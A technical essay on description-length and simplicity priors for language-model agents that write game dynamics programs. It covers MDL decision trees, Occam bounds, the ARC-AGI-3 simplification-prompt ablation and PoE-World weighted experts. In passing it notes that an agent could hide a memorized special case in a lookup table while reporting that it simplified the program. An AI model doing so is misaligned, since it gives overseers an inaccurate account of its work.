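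Sending the column directly takes 14 bits, one per morning. A tree with five leaves classifies all 14 mornings correctly, but describing it takes 18.2 bits. Stating that each leaf has no exceptions takes another 5.6, for a total of 23.8. For a leaf with n objects, k of them exceptions, the exception code sends k and then which of the possible arrangements occurred. This takes lg(b + 1) + lg C(n, k) bits, where lg is the base-2 logarithm, b is an upper limit on k, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n. Splitting only on humidity reduces the exceptions to 11.9 bits, but describing the one-question tree by the same scheme takes 7 more, for a total of 18.9. Quinlan and Rivest conclude that with so little data it's best to ask no questions and guess that every new morning is suitable.

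They also consider a tree that splits on the object's number, which is the row label in the table. Each leaf then contains one morning, so the tree makes no mistakes. Many earlier methods for growing trees tended to choose attributes with many values for this reason. Under the two-part code, each of the 14 leaves needs one bit to mark it as a leaf and one to give its class, so the leaves alone take 28 bits, twice as many as sending the answers directly. The state guards in the room fail similarly because they take more bits to encode than the facts they record.

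On six larger data sets, with two thirds of the examples used to build trees and the rest to test them, the method was roughly as accurate as an established algorithm on four and usually produced smaller trees. On the other two, its trees were probably too small. On one set of chess-like endgame data, it built a tree with 15 leaves that misclassified 17.9% of the test examples, while the other algorithm averaged 62.6 leaves and a 13.6% error rate. Quinlan and Rivest suspected that their encoding of trees was inefficient, which would make every branch add more to the description length than it should.

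They then changed the sum to t + c·d, where t is the bits for the tree, d is the bits for the exceptions, and c is a weight. With c = 2, the endgame tree grew to 35 leaves and its error fell to 11.5%. On the other problem data set, the error fell from 20.5% to 13.5%. A weight of 8 produced much larger trees without a consistent gain, and on a credit data set it undid the improvement from c = 2. They had little theory to justify any value other than 1.

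### What a short program guarantees

Two-part codes compare programs on the record. A theorem from the 1980s connects length to accuracy on new data. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved the original version in *Occam's razor* (1987). They showed that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations is also a learning algorithm, in the sense that its predictions are probably approximately correct. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give an explicit bound. Draw N transitions independently from some distribution, and take the shortest program that fits them all, with length L in bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new draws from the same distribution is at most

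(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

For a 500-bit program and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 346.6 + 3.0 = 349.6. With 1,000 transitions, the bound on the error rate is 35%, and with 5,000 it is 7%. Getting the bound below 5% takes about 7,000 transitions. These are worst-case figures, and a program like the one for the room would usually have a much lower error rate.

Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* gives a short proof. A bad program, meaning one that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of the distribution, fits N independent draws with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). This probability is tiny for any one program, but with enough candidates some bad program is likely to fit by luck. At most 2^L programs have a length of L bits or less, so the probability that any bad one fits is at most 2^L × e^(−εN). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

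The memorizing program grows by 48.6 bits with each transition, so L ln 2 / N is 33.7 no matter how large N becomes. This bounds the error rate at 3,370%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The bound falls below 100% only if the program is shorter than about 1.44 bits per transition. Kearns and Vazirani make the same point about storing the whole sample in a table, which is always consistent with the sample but which nobody would expect to predict anything. A few special cases in an otherwise general program raise the bound less. With 1,000 transitions, each state guard raises it by 2.4 percentage points, and ten of them raise it from 35% to 59%.

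The theorem's proof relies on short programs being few and makes no use of their being simple, as Shalizi (2010) points out in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. People therefore go too far when they cite the theorem as proof that simple explanations are more likely to be true. Any small set of programs fixed in advance would do. Shalizi's example is a small list of rules with astronomically large serial numbers, almost all of which are very long programs. Any rule on the list that fits the data gets a similar guarantee, because the list has few members. Herrmann (2018), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proves a parallel theorem that would, by the same reasoning, justify preferring complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply to Herrmann and place the original results in a restricted setting, with noiseless and independent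 samples. According to Shalizi, they also call Herrmann's complexity-seeking algorithms ill-defined, which Shalizi considers unfair because the original algorithms also depend on the choice of representation.

For dynamics programs, the bound supports a short program that fits a lot of data, but it gives no reason to expect the environment's real rules to be short. We can expect short rules in games because a person designed them and wrote them as code, and people seldom write a game as a list of thousands of unrelated events.

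### Transitions from an acting agent

The bound assumes independent draws, but each transition in an agent's record begins in the state where the last one ended. Suppose the agent walks back and forth along the top row of the room, from (1, 1) to (8, 1), for 1,000 moves while the crate stays where it is. The record contains only 14 different transitions, seven in each direction. The step (1 − ε)^N in the proof treats them as 1,000 separate chances to catch a wrong program, but there were at most 14. A program with no rules for pushing, moving vertically or the tile would pass all of them.

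The agent also chooses its actions using the program that the record is supposed to test. If the program wrongly predicts that a route is blocked, the planner avoids that route and the error never shows up in the record. After a repair, the planner goes to new places, which changes the distribution of recorded transitions. New levels change it more abruptly.

Schwoebel and colleagues, whose lookup program replayed random play perfectly but failed most of the probes, also tested a small neural network. Trained on 10,000 random transitions, the network got 50% of the probes exactly right. When they made the quantities in the probes ten times larger, it got none right. The bound covers only more of the same behavior, and a model can predict that well while predicting poorly elsewhere.

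Repetition also distorts the two-part code. If the agent steps down from (7, 1) twice with the crate in the same place, the second jump counts as another 23.3-bit exception, and adding the cell guard now shortens the total description. But the second event contains no new information about the tile, so it can't help decide between the cell guard and the state guard. In a deterministic room, counting only distinct transitions would fix this.

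Independent samples wouldn't prevent shortcuts either. Yang and colleagues show that the shortest rule consistent with the training data can be a shortcut that works only on that data. In their example, a language model breaks a problem into subproblems and can see all the intermediate work in one text. If an intermediate value always equals the final answer in training, copying that value is a shorter rule than computing the answer, so the simplicity prior favours copying. In their tests, models that could see the full text kept up with models that saw only the current subproblem on problems similar to the training ones. On somewhat longer problems, the accuracy of the full-text models collapsed, while the others stayed accurate.

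### Length in which language?

All these figures depend on the code that turns programs into bits. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another. The invariance theorem guarantees that the shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are. But he notes that the theorem is of little use for small samples, where the choice of hypothesis can depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

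In the room example, the cell guard has 67 characters, including indentation and line breaks, so in plain text at 8 bits per character it takes 536 bits instead of 33. If an exception still takes 23.3 bits, the branch shortens the total description only from the 24th jump onward. Quinlan and Rivest describe the same effect in decision trees, where an inefficient code for trees makes them too small and an inefficient code for exceptions makes them too large.

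Description length depends just as much on what the language already provides. The type guard, which tests whether the target is a teleporter, needs 20 bits for its branch. The observation shows where the coloured tile is, but the program's room description needs an entry for the tile's partner. That entry takes 13.3 bits for the two cells and, say, 5 for punctuation, bringing the type guard to 38.3 bits. The cell guard is 5 bits shorter, so in the first room the simplicity prior favours it, even though it will fail in the second. Once the record includes both rooms, the type guard needs 56.6 bits and two cell guards need at least 66.6. If a library already had a function for teleporters that cut the branch to 10 bits, the type guard would be shorter from the start.

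A library can also hide special cases. If the library's length isn't counted, a language model can move the state guard into a helper function and leave a short call in its place. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, avoid this by counting the library once and then adding the length of each program given the library. They measure length as the negative log probability of the code under a language model. Their system rewrites groups of separate programs around shared functions and keeps only candidates that pass at least as many tests as the originals.

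They chose description length over token count (tokens are the small units into which code is split) because minimizing size alone rewards short but unreadable programs, like those written for Perl golf, a game of writing the shortest possible program. On sets of competition programs, the rewrites with the best description length also had fewer tokens and fewer paths through the code, but choosing rewrites by either of those counts did not give the best description length. In a small test, four of the paper's authors compared pairs of rewrites for 19 problems without knowing the scores. Their preferences agreed best with description length, although token count was a reasonable proxy.

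Token count is especially misleading for special cases. Python splits the state guard into 30 tokens, and only five of them (four numbers and the word "down") identify the memorized event. Those five account for 15.3 of the guard's 35.3 bits, because each could easily have been something else, while the brackets and the `return` are almost predictable. Token count weighs all 30 equally, so a short lookup full of arbitrary numbers can look simpler than a slightly longer rule.

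Measuring description length with a language model can make another special case look worthwhile even when a rewrite would be shorter. After one state guard, a second with the same shape and destination is easy to predict. It adds only 8.6 bits, for the new cell and action, which is well under the 23.3 bits for an exception. As whole programs, however, two state guards take 43.9 bits and one cell guard takes 33.3. A repair loop therefore has to compare complete rewrites, but most loops evaluate only the next patch.

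Other systems use looser measures. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) combines four counts, including lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. It compares them with a reference solution that uses a mature library in its usual style, so an agent gains less from cryptic code. Each state guard raises cyclomatic complexity, but storing the same jump in a lookup table does not. Description length does count the table entry. Once the program contains the lookup, each further entry for a cell, an action and a destination adds only about 20.3 bits, slightly less than an exception. Much of the penalty that kept special cases out came from the syntax allowance.

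*Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a hypothesis's token count instead of program length, and replaces the prior 2^−L with a score that falls linearly from 1 to 0, which is a much gentler penalty. The score depends on the shortest and longest candidates, so the same program can score differently when the other candidates change. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), Baek, Lee and colleagues train a neural network to explain how one image turns into another by a sequence of learned operations. To choose the number of operations, they multiply the error by a penalty that grows exponentially with length. This works for images, where the error is practically never zero. A dynamics program that passes exact replay has zero error, so the product is zero at any length, and a program with 41 branches would again tie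 with a general one.

### Exact replay and rules seen once

Requiring exact replay means that no transition can be listed as an exception. In Quinlan and Rivest's sum t + c·d, this corresponds to letting c, the weight on exceptions, grow without limit, which they note leads to a perfect tree if one exists. With 1,000 transitions in the room and a single jump, the cell guard gives a smaller sum than listing the jump as an exception once c exceeds 1.43. The threshold is 1.52 for the state guard and 2.09 for memorizing the whole transition.

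Description length can still help under exact replay by ranking the programs that pass. The cell guard is 2 bits shorter than the state guard, so a search for the shortest passing program would choose it, although 2 bits is far too small a margin to rely on. The loops in the previous section stop at the first program that passes, so they don't compare lengths. Some agents approximate the search for the shortest program by asking the language model to simplify its code, which Rodionov calls a "practical proxy" for description length.

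There is a good argument for requiring a program to match every transition in a deterministic room whose whole state is visible, because an error there is never noise and each exception means that a rule is missing. Programs that matched every transition have also been very useful. Aguilar Martín gave a language model the rules of Connect Four and some sample games, had it write a simulator, and repaired the simulator until its accuracy was 1.0. A search program that planned with the simulator won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing moves directly. However, the model had the rules in words and didn't need to infer them from a few surprises. In his ablation study on ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov writes that a mismatch can point to a clue the agent overlooked, but that matching every frame exactly may also lead the agent to fit incidental visual details.

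If the environment is random or has a hidden variable, the same visible state and action can have different outcomes, and exact replay forces the program to memorize accidental ones. Equal weights may also be too lenient here. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) builds on a 2004 result by Grünwald and Langford, which showed that with noisy labels, the equal-weight rule can in the worst case fail to reach the best achievable error even with unlimited data, because it penalizes length too little. Equal weights penalized length too much in Quinlan and Rivest's endgame tree, where data were limited and the code probably penalized branches too heavily, so no single weight is right for both situations.

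The most serious drawback of a simplicity prior in games is that it drops true rules that have been observed only once. Quinlan and Rivest acknowledge that their method omits dependencies that appear in only a few cases, which helps when the data are noisy. In the room, the shortest description after the first jump still predicts ordinary floor at (7, 2). The planner may therefore send the agent across that tile again, and only a second jump justifies adding a branch to the program.

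In a small room, one more exception takes few bits to record, but some rules apply only once per level. If the rule that a door opens when the agent arrives with a key takes 60 bits to write, and each exception takes 23.3 bits, the rule shortens the program only from the third door on. An agent that strictly minimized description length would finish or fail the first two levels without the rule in its program. The bound has the same weakness, because it counts errors by how often they occur and not by how much they matter to a plan. The rare episode endings that spoiled planning for Dainese and colleagues are errors of this kind.

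The preference for the shorter program is even stronger when the record contains no example of a rule. If the agent has never pushed the crate against a wall, deleting the check for that case shortens the program without worsening its fit to the record, and no calculation on the record can justify restoring the check.

A planner can avoid part of this problem if it can see the exceptions as well as the program. The agent can mark (7, 2) as a cell where the program has been wrong, rather than adding a branch or ignoring the jump. It can then keep the cell off important routes and enter it from another side when it can spare a move. If the agent also jumped from (6, 2), the cell guard would become the shortest description, and the state guard would no longer be a complete explanation.

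## Asking a language model to simplify its own code

Few agents that write dynamics programs compute a description length. Most designers instead ask the language model in plain English for short, general code and leave it to interpret those terms. This request is easy to write and works for any programming language, but it produces no number for comparing two programs. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether it removes special cases.

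### A sentence in the first prompt

In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) ask for general code in the first prompt of their game-playing agent, TheoryCoder. The agent takes up to ten random actions. GPT-4o then receives the transitions and a written description of the game, and writes a Python function that predicts the next state. The researchers tell it to "avoid hardcoding anything from the state dictionary keys". They also tell it that later levels will bring more mechanics and that colours may change, and suggest checking how an object's name ends instead of listing the objects.

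The keys are names such as `rock_obj`, and their values are coordinates. Taken literally, the instruction forbids names but allows coordinates, so it would do little in the 10 by 10 room. The state guard, which tests whether the agent is at (7, 1) and moving down, contains only values, so GPT-4o would have to follow the broader request for generality to avoid it.

Special cases usually get in during repairs. The repair prompt leaves out the sentence about keys but still asks GPT-4o to generalize. Ahmed and colleagues print one repair from Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player pushes words around to form rules. Forming "rock is flag" turns every rock into a flag, which the program had failed to predict. GPT-4o added a function that checks for the sentence "rock is flag" and, if it finds it, moves the rocks' coordinates to the flags. The function works wherever the rocks are, so it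 doesn't memorize one state. But in the game, "X is Y" can turn any X into a Y, and "rock is wall" would need another branch.

On 13 levels of one version of Baba Is You, TheoryCoder needed only seven calls to GPT-4o, and the resulting program handled all 40 levels of another version without changes. We can't tell whether the instruction to simplify helped, because Ahmed and colleagues never ran the agent without it. They also gave the agent hand-written planning concepts, such as forming and breaking a rule, which probably helped GPT-4o organize its code.

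### Separate turns for simplification

Rodionov tested a much heavier version of the simplification request in an ablation study in June and July 2026. He built four variants of one agent, each adding something to the previous one. All four use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can write files and run Python while it plays.

The textual variant keeps a description of the game's rules in a text file. The executable variant must also maintain a program that simulates the game and a planner that uses it. The simplification variant gets the same instructions as the executable one, plus messages during the game with requests for Codex to simplify what it has written. The verification variant gets those messages too, and must keep its program in a fixed format that supplied scripts can check by exact replay.

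The executable variant's main prompt already includes an instruction to keep the implementation as simple as possible while preserving useful planning, and TheoryCoder's prompt includes roughly the same instruction. The comparison between the executable and simplification variants therefore measures the effect of adding repeated requests for simplicity, in separate turns, to that initial instruction.

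A small control program sends the messages. Codex plays until it finishes a level or loses, then returns control. On the first level and at the very start of the second, the controller sends one light simplification prompt before telling Codex to play on. After that, it sends four prompts in a row each time Codex returns control. The average game has about seven levels (183 levels in 25 games). If Codex finishes every level of a seven-level game on its first attempt, it receives one light prompt and then four prompts after each of levels 2 to 6, for a total of 21. Each lost attempt on a later level adds four more. The controller doesn't read the code, so it sends the same prompts whether the program is tangled or tidy.

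In the light prompt, Rodionov tells Codex to assume that the real game is simpler than its current program. Codex should look at the recorded screens again for a kind of object, state variable or shared rule that would make the special handling unnecessary. It should then test simpler ideas against the record, keep the simplest one that fits, and update the text file along with the code.

In the first of the three longer passes, Codex looks for places where the program follows the observed sequence of events too literally, merges case-by-case behavior into shared rules, and moves facts about single levels from the rules into data. In the second, it lists every rule, object type and state variable that looks too specific and checks whether the evidence requires each distinction. In the third, it should drop any concept that exists only because the program grew piece by piece, and be able to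 state the game's goal in one short sentence and its mechanics in a few. The fourth prompt is for simplifying the planner in the same way, so that one search method works for all levels.

The light prompt suits the room well. After the jump from (7, 1) to (2, 7), a program with the state guard checks the agent's starting cell and direction, though the recorded transitions don't require either check. A question about kinds of object draws attention to the coloured tile, and so to the type guard, which tests whether the target is a teleporter. The instruction to move level-specific facts into data is riskier, because Codex could follow it by building either the partner table or the table of memorized jumps. Both leave the transition function free of coordinates.

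Replaying the record also can't catch a simplification that drops a real exception the agent hasn't encountered. If Codex simplified the rule for the one-way hatch from the first section, it would replace a true rule with a false one, and the new rule would pass replay because the agent has never entered the tile from the side. Rodionov's prompts rely on such exceptions being rare, and he tells Codex that the mechanics are simple. That assumption is reasonable for ARC-AGI-3, whose games people designed for other people to work out. It would be less safe in a simulated business or a tax system.

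### What the prompts changed

Rodionov ran each variant on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort, high and extra high. Each combination played each game once, starting with an empty workspace, for 400 playthroughs in total. He scored them with the benchmark's own measure, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), which has a maximum of 100. He also measured token use, weighted by price so that output tokens count more than input tokens.

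The table compares the executable variant with the simplification variant. The counts of games come from his per-game results.

| Model and effort | RHAE, executable | RHAE, with simplification | Games better / worse / equal | Unsolved levels | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 33.54 | 30.60 | 15 / 9 / 1 | 92 to 88 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 44.72 | 53.10 | 11 / 9 / 5 | 73 to 59 | 1.7 times |
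| GPT-5.5, high | 51.16 | 58.35 | 14 / 9 / 2 | 53 to 34 | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 69.70 | 73.09 | 10 / 10 / 5 | 17 to 14 | 2.2 times |

With simplification, the average score rose by 3.4 to 8.4 points in three of the four settings, and the number of unsolved levels fell in all four. Results for individual games were much more mixed. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, simplification helped in ten games and hurt in ten. The average gain in that setting was 3.39 points, with a standard error of about 4.9, so chance could easily have produced it. Over all four settings, the simplification variant did better in 50 comparisons, worse in 37 and equally well in 13. If the 87 unequal pairs were fair coin tosses, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five.

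With simplification, the average score fell only in the weakest setting, GPT-5.4 at high effort. Rodionov had expected that repeated refactoring could harm an agent that hasn't yet formed a stable model of the game, especially if it must also invent the structure of its program. The per-game results support this only partly, because simplification helped in 15 of the 25 games and the loss comes from large drops in a few others, including one from 100 to 36 and another from 90 to 5.

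The worst result for simplification was a game in which the executable agent finished all six levels and scored 94.68, while the simplification agent scored 0. Without that game, simplification would score 0.9 points higher than the executable agent in this setting. The simplification agent never finished the first level, where the controller sends only the light prompt, so the longer passes can't have broken its program. It may have been an unlucky run.

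With only one playthrough per game, it's impossible to tell whether a low score came from bad luck or a bad method. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification variant scored 4.76 on a game where it had scored 100 with the weaker GPT-5.4 at the same effort. In a block of runs that Rodionov discarded because a server restart interrupted them, an agent spent 1,008 actions on a first level that takes a human 61. He calls such failures tunnel vision. The simplification prompts tell Codex not to defend its model, but they are based mainly on the assumption that the model is too complicated, so they may not help an agent stuck on a wrong idea that is already simple.

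He later added a different message for that problem. If an agent loses after taking more than 50 further actions on a level, the controller prompts it to review its attempts, work out what it has overlooked and form a new hypothesis. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification variant's score rose from 74.78 to 82.01. He had also made the game software faster, which may explain part of the gain.

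### What the comparison leaves out

Rodionov compared scores but did not measure special-casing, whether by counting branches that test coordinates, measuring program length, or checking predictions on transitions outside the record. Better scores could come from fewer special cases or from extra time to think. The prompts had Codex return to the recorded screens up to four times after each level, and the simplification agents used about twice as many tokens. A control given the same number of neutral messages, such as requests to review its notes, would help separate the two explanations. Rodionov has published the agents' programs, so someone could still count the special cases in them.

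The textual variant's results weaken any claim that simplification made the code better. This variant has no code to maintain, yet with GPT-5.5 it scored 58.85 at high effort and 72.51 at extra high, against 58.35 and 73.09 for the simplification variant, and it used less than half as many tokens. With this model, the simplification prompts did little more than recover the performance the agent lost by having to maintain a simulator. Rodionov suggests that an unconstrained simulator diverts effort from solving the game. The text agents could still write throwaway scripts and reuse them later in the same conversation.

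With GPT-5.4 at extra high effort, however, the simplification variant scored highest, at 53.10, compared with 44.72 for the executable variant and 40.67 for the textual variant. A weaker model may gain more from working out its ideas in code, although at high effort GPT-5.4 scored lowest with simplification.

The verification variant beat the simplification variant in every setting, by 0.6 to 8.6 points, but exact replay is only one of several differences between them. The verification variant also has a main prompt that is much stricter about special cases. Under this prompt, Codex must hardcode as little as possible, keep level layouts and ad hoc special cases out of the transition function unless they are absolutely necessary, and never load recorded observations into it. Codex also receives templates and a fixed division of the program into parts. The scores can't separate the effect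 of these rules from the effect of replay.

The study has no variant with verification but without simplification, and none with text and simplification. Rodionov lists both as future work. The first would be especially useful for the weakest setting, where the verification variant received the same simplification prompts and scored 39.16, the best of the four. Refactoring may do no harm when the program's structure is fixed and a script reports each mistake, or verification might have scored even higher without the simplification prompts.

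### Stronger models and current scores

In the main study, using a better model or more effort often changed the score more than the choice of variant did. The mean score across the four variants rose from 34.36 with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 72.52 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort. Rodionov then ran the textual and verification variants with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Variant, GPT-5.6 Sol | Effort | RHAE | Unsolved levels | Actions | Cost tokens, millions |
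|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | extra high | 92.34 | 5 | not given | 32.32 |
| Verification | extra high | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
| Textual | maximum | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| Verification | maximum | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

Even the text agent at maximum effort finished the games in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135 for all 183 levels. It did not maintain a simulator, take simplification turns or use replay. The verification agent scored a little higher but used about three times as many tokens. Rodionov did not run the simplification variant with GPT-5.6, so these results don't show whether the prompts alone still help. Scores on the public games are so close to 100 that running it there probably wouldn't have answered the question.

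The public games are also the easier part of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out after the games had become public and may have been trained on material about them. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked internet access, but a model could still recognize a game from its screen. ARC Prize keeps a semi-private set of games for comparing models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the best verified score on that set rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to only 7.78% in July. The July score came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which got close to the maximum score on the public set in Rodionov's agents.

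Most of that gap comes from the software around the model. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the official test. The same model reached 95.35% with their own setup, in which it writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against the record and plans with it. Their setup reran games that scored below 80 with more effort and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the figure. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score by changing the test setup to preserve the model's reasoning, without asking it to write a program. The agents in Rodionov's study had a similar advantage, because Codex plays a whole game in one continuing conversation.

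By September the semi-private games were nearly solved too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard test, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In a version that preserves its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 100% with preserved reasoning in December, scored 70.3% on the standard test, according to Faisal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard test with 81.2%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard test and 97.5% with preserved reasoning. In the separate competition, where solutions have to run offline, the winning team reached 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

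These differences of 30 to 50 points between two ways of handling memory are much larger than the gains of 3 to 8 points from simplification prompts, although the models and games differ. ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", writing the mechanics as logical rules and tracking the state in its own shorthand. If strong models compress what they learn anyway, a reminder to simplify may add little. But the observation concerns the model's reasoning about games, and ARC Prize did not examine programs for special cases. A compact shorthand could contain a memorized jump as easily as a rule about tiles.

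### Scoring the rewrite

An explicit score can replace the model's judgment about whether a rewrite is simpler. The idea comes from library learning, in which a system solves many small programming tasks and then looks for pieces that the solutions share. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) turns a shared piece into a new function if that reduces the total length of the library and the solutions. Its programs use a small formal language in which every program has a definite length in bits. In LILO (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposes solutions and a compression algorithm searches for shared pieces. The language model then names and describes the new functions so that it can use them in later tasks.

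The refactoring system of Kovačič and colleagues applies the same idea to ordinary Python. Refactoring normally means changing code without changing what it does, and the original tests check this. But replacing the state guard with the type guard changes the program's predictions for three other directions in this room and for every teleporter in the next. A rewrite that preserved behavior exactly would keep the special case, so simplifying a dynamics program means proposing a new hypothesis. In the first pass, Rodionov therefore tells Codex that its job is to compress the dynamics, not to preserve them.

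This kind of scoring suits games with several levels, because each level can be treated as one task in a collection. A rule that works in five levels is written once and saves code in all five, while memorized jumps need separate branches for each level. Rodionov's agents don't carry anything from one game to the next, so they could build a library only within a game.

The compression search by Case and Danger uses an explicit score and no language model. It returns a set of weighted answers, which is useful when several repairs fit equally well. Case and Danger offer only design sketches for ARC-AGI-3.

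Prompts and scores fail in different places, so an agent could use both. It could ask for several simplified programs, discard those that fail exact replay and keep the one with the shortest description. After one jump in the room, though, the cell guard would score better than the type guard because it is 5 bits shorter in the encoding of the previous section. The light prompt's question about kinds of object would favor the type guard, which is right in both rooms. That question reflects the fact that games tend to have types of things with shared behavior, which the bit count does not take into account. The score is more useful when Codex moves the jump into a table and reports that it has simplified the program, because the table entry still counts toward the program's length.

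## Changing the model's form: small weighted rules, new object types, hidden variables

Simplification prompts and length scores don't change the form of a dynamics program. It is still one function that reads a fixed list of state entries, and a special case is a branch inside it. Some researchers have changed the form by splitting the function into many small rules with learned weights, or by adding object types and variables to the state so that a rule can refer to an object instead of its coordinates.

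### Hundreds of small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) replaces the single function with hundreds of short Python programs, called experts. It models two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and dodges skulls to reach a key. An object detector lists each object's type, position and velocity. One expert might encode the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another the rule that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2.

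Ten synthesis modules write the experts, each covering a different kind of change, such as how objects move by themselves or how they appear and vanish. One module, ActionSynthesizer, turns a single transition into text that lists what an object is touching, the action, and the changes that followed. GPT-4o proposes four possible reasons for the changes, for example that players touching a ladder get a vertical velocity of −4. A second prompt asks GPT-4o to turn each reason into a function that changes one attribute.

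The prompts block the most obvious kind of special case that could come from writing rules from one transition. They forbid object IDs in the reasons, and the functions look up objects by type and test for contact with a ready-made method. After the jump from (7, 1) to (2, 7) in the 10 by 10 room, the module would probably write a rule about agents touching a teleporter tile. That rule could still hard-code the outcome, because the text describes changes as velocities and so gives the jump as 5 columns left and 6 rows down. In the second room, where the teleporter at (4, 6) leads to (8, 3), the same displacement would put an agent entering from above outside the walls.

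Each function sets an exact value, and the system converts it into a probability distribution with a peak at that value and a little probability everywhere else. If the function doesn't set an attribute, or its guard doesn't hold, the distribution for that attribute is uniform. The model then multiplies the distributions:

p(o′ | h) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(o′ | h)^θᵢ

Here o′ is the next observation, h is the history of observations and actions, pᵢ is the distribution from expert i, and θᵢ is that expert's weight. A weight of zero removes an expert's influence, and a larger weight gives the peak of its distribution more influence. A uniform distribution multiplies every outcome by the same number, so it cancels when the model rescales the product to sum to one. The model does this rescaling separately for each attribute of each object, which keeps the calculation small.

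The system sets the weights with L-BFGS, a gradient method that suits small data sets. It maximizes the log probability of the recorded observations minus a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute weights, and afterwards deletes every expert whose weight is below 0.01. The agent then plays, which adds observations to the record, and the cycle repeats.

### A rule that fires once

Suppose we apply this procedure to two experts: one that covers ordinary movement, and the state guard, which fires only when the agent is at (7, 1) and moves down. Each gives 99% probability to the cell it predicts and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 99 cells. The movement expert is right in 40 recorded transitions and wrong about the jump.

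The log ratio between a peak and any other cell is ln 9,801 = 9.19. As the state guard's weight increases, the fit therefore improves at a rate of 9.19 × (1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the jump's real outcome, while the penalty rises at a rate of 1. The two rates balance at p = 0.89, and solving for both weights gives 1.07 for ordinary movement and 1.30 for the state guard. The state guard, which memorizes the jump, gets the larger weight, about 130 times the deletion threshold, because it must outweigh the movement rule in the one transition where it fires.

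As with exact replay, a transition can count against a rule only if the rule fires on it and predicts badly. The state guard never fires on such a transition, but the row-2 rule that swaps the agent's coordinates does, so it loses weight.

The penalty works better if the pool also contains the general rule about teleporters. After one jump, the two rules predict the same transition, so any division of weight between them is equally good. If the agent then jumps from (6, 2), only the general rule fires there. At the general rule's best weight, the gain from the two jumps balances the penalty, with half coming from each. The state guard fires on only one of the jumps, so it would gain half as much for the same penalty. Its weight therefore goes to zero, and the system deletes it. The weights remove a memorized transition only if a language model has written the general rule and the record contains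 a second case.

These results also depend on summing the log probabilities over all transitions, as the published formula does. If the fit averaged them instead, the penalty would remove any rule in this example that fires once in a record of ten or more transitions, including both the state guard and true rules.

### Scores on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues first gave the system a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each game. The demonstrations showed the mechanics but not successful play, and the one for Montezuma's Revenge never earned a reward. They also built a variant of each game from the same kinds of objects. The Pong variant has three balls and three opponents, and the Montezuma's Revenge variant has more skulls and a different map. In the table, PPO is a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and a Pong score is the player's points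 minus the opponents'.

| Method | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

WorldCoder's single program for Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly around the map and included a gun that the game doesn't have. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that a single program offers no fine-grained way to give less weight to its faulty parts. The weighted version is harder to read, with more than 4,000 lines compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder.

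The score of 100 means that the agent reached the key. With learned checks that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player on a rope whose body is out of line with it, the planner reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts on the original map and 4 of 9 on the variant. Without the checks, it succeeded in 2 of 9 attempts on each map.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the weighted rules predicted 93% of object attributes correctly on the demonstration and 76% on frames from random play. WorldCoder predicted 75% and 58%. Both methods lost 17 points, so the new form didn't narrow the gap between recorded and new frames. Some of that gap would exist without memorization, because random play reaches situations that the demonstration avoided. The weighted rules also predicted 83% correctly on the variant map, so many of them must be general.

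### Rules that apply only sometimes

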